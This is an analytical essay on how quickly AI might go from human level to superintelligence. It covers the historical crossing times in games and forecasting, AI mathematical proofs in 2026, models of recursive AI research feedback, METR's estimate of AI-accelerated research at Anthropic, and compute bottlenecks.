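Past progress gives some idea of whether AI slows down at human level. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the figure for Go at more than 30 years, ending in 2017. AI Impacts (2020) also found that AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. On ImageNet, a photo-recognition test, AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in only 3 years.

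Chess and Go show no sign of a barrier at the level of the best humans. By 2020, chess programs had been improving for 11 years after passing that level, and Go programs for 3. But the games also show how wide the range of human ability can be. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* argues that if narrow AI usually takes a long time to cross that range, general AI will probably take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. Combining many gradually improving narrow skills wouldn't obviously make the whole improve faster. The essay adds that general AI might differ because faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more data may drive progress in general AI.

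Forecasting is a more recent and broader case, since the questions cover many subjects. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 the best language models were more accurate than the median member of the public on a forecasting benchmark, but still less accurate than superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction. By July 2026 the models had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The two findings are nine months apart, although the models may have passed the public well before the first.

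Wilson's comparisons with professionals changed just as abruptly:

| Period | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots fell further behind for most of the first year, then closed nearly all of the gap in the next. The professionals' remaining lead could easily be due to chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The small change between spring and summer 2026 could also be due to chance, so it doesn't show whether the bots are slowing down at the professionals' level or about to pass it. Forecasting is therefore good evidence that AI can approach the top of the human range quickly, but not yet that it can quickly move beyond it.

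### The objection that human data sets a ceiling

AI models learn largely from what people have written, which might limit them to the level of the best human work, just as a student who only copied a teacher could never do better than the teacher. Games are an exception. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and learning from the results. However, most tasks outside games lack fixed rules and a clear winner.

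Genewein and colleagues discuss a subtler version of the objection, the hypothesis that AI trained on human work can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls this the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. It would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to work with, and they think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test of whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. In 2025 he said that AI clearly could not do it.

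If the barrier is real, AI's rapid gains on benchmarks may reflect mastery of existing knowledge and be a poor guide to how fast it would go beyond that knowledge. New concepts would also need testing against the physical world, so progress could slow to the pace of experiments. Even then, Genewein and colleagues think groups of AIs might become superintelligent through speed and numbers while each member stayed near human level.

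### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to test these ideas, because AI has settled many questions that the best human mathematicians could not. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. An ability to connect distant fields is roughly what one would expect from a system trained on writing from all of them, and it fits the abstraction barrier reasonably well.

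The 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, are harder to explain in this way. Many practical problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly, so people use approximations. The conjecture implies that for a large class of these problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In text messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the AI's construction "alien craziness" and wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to make errors detectable. Researchers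 in the field already had standard ones, called the long code and the short code, but the AI used neither.

She had only just begun to read the proof, and almost nobody yet understood any of the new proofs. She also suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. People were still working in the field too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Still, an AI limited to imitation would not invent a new kind of code to settle a question that had defeated the specialists.

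AI has also contradicted expert opinion. Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers by the school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Mathematicians have known of faster methods since the late 1960s, and many were very confident that the exponent could be brought arbitrarily close to 2. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can have a lower one. Doubling the size of the grids therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best method, compared with 8 with the school method. If AI could only reproduce the views in its training data, it would have been more likely to look for a proof that the exponent could approach 2.

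More famous problems were solved in the same month. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof took 17.4 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expected mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms. One of his readers pointed to a possible human proof from several months earlier, about a fiftieth as long. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

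Famous problems may make AI systems look better than they are, since companies announce their successes. First Proof (2026) ran a more controlled test on ten research problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. The AI systems had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system solved nine problems for a total of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36.

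These results refute the simple claim that AI trained on human work can't surpass the best humans at difficult intellectual work, but they don't refute the abstraction barrier. People had already posed the famous questions in human concepts, and no proof required an AI to look at the physical world and work out which concepts to use. Genewein and colleagues would class most AI theorem-proving as combining familiar ideas or exploring an existing field, rather than creating a new way of thinking. Once mathematicians understand the strange code in the Unique Games proof and try to use it elsewhere, it may become clearer whether it is a new way of thinking.

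### From mathematics to other work

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof. An AI can make millions of attempts and find out which are right without human examples. There is no equivalent check for a legal strategy, a school timetable or a plan to win back an unhappy client. Even within mathematics, the AI systems in the First Proof test did worse on qualities a proof checker can't grade. Experts judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of the best system's answers received negative average scores for their writing.

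The difference was larger in ordinary jobs. In July 2026, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* reported on a University of California, Berkeley study in which popular models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later, so the scores may already be out of date. But the scores came after AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture, so its success in mathematics is not a safe basis for assuming it is equally good at other work.

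### Limits on a superintelligence

A superintelligence would still be subject to the laws of physics. Even at the speed of light, a message and its reply take at least 40 milliseconds to travel between two data centres 6,000 kilometres apart. That would feel like about eleven hours to a mind that ran a million times faster than a person's. Slower processes would matter more. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless someone can simulate the human body accurately enough to replace the trial. Incomplete measurements would also limit how well any intelligence could predict the weather or an economy.

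Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could do, and AI has helped to find some of these limits. No superintelligence could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. The Unique Games proof means that, unless P = NP, no AI will find a fast method that beats the standard approximations on every case of the problems the proof covers. Such limits often apply only to the worst cases or to perfect answers. Playing provably perfect chess would require a search too large for any foreseeable computer, but programs that run on a phone play far better than any human.

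For this reason, Genewein and colleagues do not think we can tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are near the limits of what is physically possible.

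## How AI that does AI research could shorten the gap

Speed, copying and cheaper computation could carry AI past human level even if people went on doing all the AI research. If AI did the research, the gap between AGI and superintelligence could be much shorter, because each improvement would help to produce the next. This is the intelligence explosion that Good predicted in 1965, and his argument for it has four steps:

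1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to dispute, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 needs evidence. A machine that designs better than any person may not be able to design anything much better than itself, and each improvement can be smaller than the last. If the first improvement raised a machine's ability by 10%, the second by 5%, the third by 2.5% and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. An explosion follows only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down, though Good thought it would "unquestionably"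 follow. Research usually gets harder because people make the easiest discoveries first.

### A simple model of the feedback

A model with two assumptions is enough to compare these effects. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the total amount of research that has ever gone into it:

*A* = *R*<sup>r</sup>

d*R*/d*t* = *kA*

The first line describes how hard research is. The exponent *r* is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. If *r* is 2, twice as much research makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much research to make the software twice as good. In the second line, AI does the research, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research a month. The constant *k* only sets the units.

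To find how long each doubling takes, turn the first line round to get *R* = *A*<sup>1/r</sup>. Doubling *A* multiplies *R* by 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling of the software needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new research as the doubling before it. But the AI is also twice as good at every stage of the new doubling as it was at the same stage of the last one, so it works twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

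(time for the next doubling) ÷ (time for the last doubling) = 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

When *r* is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling is quicker than the last. When *r* is below 1, each doubling is slower. Suppose that the first takes six months:

| *r* | Length of the first five doublings (months) | Total for five | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.0, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 | 38 |
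| 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | 44 | 148 |

A modest difference in *r* matters little at first but a great deal later. All three cases reach five doublings, which make the software 32 times as good, within two years of one another. By ten doublings, when the software is about a thousand times as good, the fastest case is more than nine years ahead of the slowest.

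At *r* = 1.2 the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 55 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the thing that is growing. Genewein and colleagues note that real systems run into limits long before infinity, so their growth usually follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow for automated AI research, which has only just begun. Progress speeds up for a while if *r* is above 1. Software would keep improving even if *r* were below 1, and at 0.8 it might still improve faster than human researchers could have improved it.

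### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the available data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They called the result a software intelligence explosion, an intelligence explosion that needs no additional hardware. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then tried to estimate how dramatic it would be. They count an improvement as one doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware.

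Their estimate of *r* starts from data on programs that recognise images. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training these programs doubled about 1.4 times. Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows developers to build more capable models | 2.8 |
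| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get ever-larger hardware with new algorithms to discover | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is close to a measurement of *r*. The adjustments first nearly triple it and then cut the result by more than two-thirds, and most of them rest on judgement. Without the first adjustment, the estimate would be about 0.85 by the fifth row, even before the last adjustment, and a value below 1 means that progress slows rather than accelerates. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%, so the evidence favours acceleration only slightly.

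Their model also has a second exponent, *p*, and each doubling takes 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. The simple model is the case where *p* is 1. The value of *r* still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but a *p* below 1 makes the change more gradual. Their median for *p* is 0.3, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work and because research needs experiments as well as thought. With that value and a first doubling of six months, five doublings would take 28 months at *r* = 1.2 and 33 months at *r* = 0.8, compared with 24 and 44 months in the simple model.

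### The first jump in speed

The six-month doubling time was only an example. The actual speed would depend on how much faster research became when AI first took it over, which Davidson and Houlden estimate separately. They imagine an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking going into its research.

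In Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold, so the total is about 15-fold rather than 900-fold. They also used a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a 10-fold speed-up when the question was about the total and a 28-fold speed-up when the researchers considered each source of improvement separately. Five people's guesses are weak evidence, especially when the wording of the question nearly triples the answer. Davidson and Houlden settled on a speed-up of between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold. They chose a cautious figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

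Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. An eightfold speed-up in software alone, if it lasted a year, would therefore produce four years' worth of ordinary progress in that year. They put the chance of getting more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of getting more than ten years' worth at about 20%. The three-year outcome requires a large initial jump and a value of *r* high enough that progress doesn't slow down too soon, but it doesn't require each doubling to be faster than the last. Ten years of progress in one year would need acceleration that lasted a long time.

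How long progress could keep speeding up depends on how much better software can get. A person learns everything they know with roughly 10<sup>24</sup> steps of computation in the brain, while Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first automated researcher would take about 10<sup>28</sup>. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They expect further gains beyond that, since people spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work and evolution had to build the brain out of living cells. In total they allow for between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements, a range they say involves "a fair amount of guesswork". They also assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as software nears the limit. In their median case, *r* starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, so progress would be slowing down for most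 of the way.

Roughly three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that often drifted off topic within a paragraph, from the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden suggest that six years of progress might turn 30,000 AIs that do research at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Their calculation leaves out growth in hardware, which would speed up progress, and pauses to check that the new systems are safe, which would slow it down. They call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate and put little faith in the exact numbers.

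### From automated coder to superintelligence

Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when AI can do all of the research. The model that AI Futures published in December 2025 also covers the period before it and marks the whole path with five milestones. Two of them, TED-AI and superintelligence, concern cognitive work in general, and the other three concern only AI research.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
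|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace all the human researchers as well |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice that person's lead over its median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Beat the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks |

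The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. AI Futures estimates when it will arrive by extrapolating the length of the programming tasks AI can complete and allowing for the help AI already gives researchers.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the SAR. At the start of it, the AI still lacks research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Suppose two teams write code equally fast and can each run twenty experiments a month. One team runs twenty small variations on a method that already works. The other uses three experiments to find out whether the method can work on larger models. It can't, so the team uses the other seventeen to test something else. After a year the second team may be far ahead, though it has used no more code or computing power. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding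 speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, and how quickly that taste improves.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The fastest simulated runs usually depend on what AI Futures calls a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the one before. This happens if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Good's argument is missing the same premise, but about machine design as a whole. Automating more of the coding helps less and less at this stage, because the company runs short of computing power for its experiments. Some runs go from SAR to superintelligence in months. In others, the intelligence explosion dies out, and superintelligence has to wait for more hardware.

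The main source of uncertainty therefore differs between the two models. Davidson and Houlden rely on past trends in software efficiency, which researchers have at least partly measured. AI Futures relies on estimates of research taste, which is harder to measure but probably closer to what would drive the feedback. Neither model explains well how an AI that excels at AI research would come to excel at everything else. AI Futures says that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough, and Davidson and Houlden treat capability as a single number. An automated researcher might design a better way to train an AI to do a barrister's work, but someone would still have to collect the cases, train the AI and check whether its advice was good.

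### Automated research before AGI

Automated AI research could come before AGI, although people usually imagine that AGI comes first, then automated AI research, and then superintelligence. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be excellent at AI research, whereas an AGI has to be about as good as a typical person at most kinds of mental work. Similarly, Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of them.

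Larch, an invented AI whose scores rise by one point a year, could automate AI research before or after becoming an AGI, depending on which skills the research needs. Larch reaches the level of the best human in mathematics in 2025, in programming in 2026 and in reviewing scientific literature in 2027. It becomes a Competent AGI only in 2029, because it is a poor negotiator. If AI research needed only the first three skills, Larch could automate it in 2027, two years before becoming an AGI. If research also needed the ability to run a long project as well as the best human, Larch could not automate it until 2031, two years after.

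The length of the gap depends partly on whether AI research is automated before AGI arrives. If it is, progress will already be fast when AGI arrives, and the AI's remaining weaknesses may not last long, so the gap could be very short. AGI itself would not be the cause, because the acceleration would have started earlier. A government that waited for AGI before preparing would miss the start of that acceleration.

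In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI can speed up AI research without a general agent. He pictured AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, speech recognition or engineering design, each with a limited job. He reasoned that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and that this research will produce better tools for automating whatever remains.

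On this view, the research and development process as a whole improves itself. One tool might search for better network designs, another test them and a third tune their settings, and none would need to understand the others or aim to improve itself. Drexler pointed out that programs were already finding better components for neural networks in 2017, although people still had to decide where the programs should look. He did not expect a single agent that rewrote itself to be the shortest path to an intelligence explosion, because it would be harder to build than such a collection of tools. He also thought such an agent would add little of value, since the tools could develop any new service people wanted, including agents for particular tasks.

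Drexler seems to have been right that automation would arrive piece by piece. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI is plausibly already helping to improve its successors by creating or selecting their training data, long before anyone has automated all of AI research. Drexler was less right about the form automation would take. The systems that now write code at AI companies are mostly general-purpose models that can also draft a letter or explain a tax rule, rather than narrow tools. His argument also doesn't establish Good's missing premise, because AI could speed up every task in AI research without producing an intelligence explosion if the research became harder at the same rate.

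### Anthropic's pace in 2026

The best evidence about whether the feedback has begun comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, spent the autumn of 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research there and published the results on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast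 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. AECI may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

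METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this estimate well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" before publication, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and to say where the missing evidence had mattered. It added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

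Separating AI's contribution from other causes matters because progress can speed up without automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented those models without help from AI. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

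Anthropic's own account was close to METR's, although its public wording was more cautious. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate at just under a twofold speed-up and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold when AI is the plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

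The result surprised professional forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (80% of a doubling, counted by multiplication, is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

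METR's estimate shows that AI research can speed up well before AI does all of it, but it is much weaker evidence about *r*. In the simple model, research could be moving at twice its old pace whatever the value of *r*, because *r* determines whether the pace keeps rising. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that are easy to check. A company could improve quickly at those while improving slowly at research taste.

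### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Programmers often report that AI makes them several times as fast, so a doubling of progress may look like a smaller effect than it is.

Writing code is only part of a research project. Suppose a typical experiment takes ten days: four to write the code, four to run it, and two to choose the question and interpret the answer. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the experiment takes 6.4 days and research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the experiment would take six days. A researcher could use the spare time to start other experiments, but only if the company had the computing power to run them and the researcher had more ideas worth testing.

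It is also hard to measure how much faster AI makes coding. METR timed software developers working with and without AI, and found that AI made them between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. In February, METR (2026) warned that these figures were unreliable and probably too low. More and more developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the study was losing the people who gained most from AI. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who had several AI agents working at once.

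Surveys give much higher figures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an internal survey from April in which Anthropic's staff estimated an average coding speed-up of four times. Kokotajlo's own estimate in August was about two times. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times, so even the staff's figure was far short of full automation.

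People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and working faster does not always add as much value as the speed suggests. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who can make ten charts in the time one used to take will probably make some that nobody needs. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. But it also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

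In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked backwards in three steps from METR's result to the speed-up in labour that would explain it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study and has not seen the removed evidence.

First, progress comes from both better software and more computing power. Suppose that each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast as normal. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, since AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

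Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. With the same number of experiments, doubling that rate then takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, each new improvement takes more work than it would have at the start. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up in total, meaning that everything a researcher does, including reading, thinking and talking, would have to happen ten times as fast. Giving each researcher nine human assistants would achieve much less, because the ten people would have to coordinate.

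Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both numbers are very uncertain and such staff reports have probably been too high before. If the true speed-up in labour is only threefold or fourfold, either experiments matter less than Cotra assumes or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

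Her last step also suggests how to learn something about *r* from future measurements. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to keep progress at double its former pace. If that help keeps growing and the pace stays at double, research is getting harder about as fast as AI is getting better, and *r* is close to 1. If the pace climbs to three and then four times the former one, with no faster growth in computing power, *r* is probably above 1.

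## What could make the gap long

An AI that did all the research at an AI company would still need computers for its experiments, promising ideas to try, and a way to tell whether the results were good. Someone would have to pay for the research, and a government could order a halt to it. If any of these constraints held the research back long enough, superintelligence might arrive decades after AGI.

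### Too few computers for the experiments

AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models and seeing what happens, which takes a lot of computing power. A company that replaced its researchers with a million AI systems would have far more ideas to test but no more computers to test them on.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, companies use about 20% more computing power per researcher at an elasticity of 2, but only about 5% more at 0.5. At zero they don't change the ratio, because each input is useless without the other, like taxis and drivers.

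A standard formula combines the two inputs. With equal shares for each, it is:

*Y* = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is computing power, *L* is research labour and σ is the elasticity. All three quantities start at 1. Now hold *K* at 1 and let *L* grow. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, and *Y* can never exceed:

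(½)<sup>1/ρ</sup> = 2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so unlimited AI labour at most doubles the speed of progress. At 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so it multiplies the speed by at most 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16.

| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
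| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

Elsewhere in the economy, estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital run from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Those figures imply ceilings from just under 2 to about 100.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research. They collected wages, staff numbers and computing costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But bigger models may need bigger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest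 models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the first estimate is right, a shortage of computers need not stop an intelligence explosion, but if the second is right, extra AI researchers would add nothing unless they had more computers.

The data can't settle which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and pricing computing power differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, from a report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true one stayed constant, but the second estimate could be badly distorted if it changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026)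 cites a very different figure for the same company and year, with about 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings on elasticity inconclusive.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect computing power to matter less than the economy-wide figures suggest. Those figures come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while AI might multiply research labour a millionfold. They are also based on hiring more workers, rather than cleverer or faster ones. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

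Forethought answers the objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. It argues that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of computers, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good reason to doubt the estimate of zero. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which would let progress speed up at least 32-fold before it hit the ceiling. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

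There is now some direct evidence that good judgement can save computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models and 24 human experts on eight research problems. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours. The models and experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code. To reach the same score, the best expert on each problem needed on average 2.3 times as much computing power as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the leading models have doubled in efficiency every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

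Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if that trend carried over to research at AI companies, it would raise the chance of a taste-only singularity in AI Futures' model from 51% to 88%. However, the models' final scores, as opposed to the computing power they needed, showed no acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months. Experiments on one chip also provide little evidence about whether small experiments can replace large ones, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

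### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. People catch the slow fish in the shallows first, and each later fish takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI systems doing research might read faster and remember more than people, but Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

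His evidence from computer chips supports both sides. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies spent so much more on research. As ideas get harder to find, progress slows only if research effort fails to keep up. People supplied the extra effort for chips, but in an intelligence explosion better AI would supply it. In the simple model of the feedback, *r* determines whether it would supply enough.

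Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's index of capabilities to make a rough estimate of whether AI progress can now keep speeding up without more people or computers. The inputs to AI research and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that doubling the research effort doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. For progress to keep speeding up, those 4.5 points would have to at least double the research effort again, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. They put the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents came out, though it has been rising. They published this estimate in September, two months before METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

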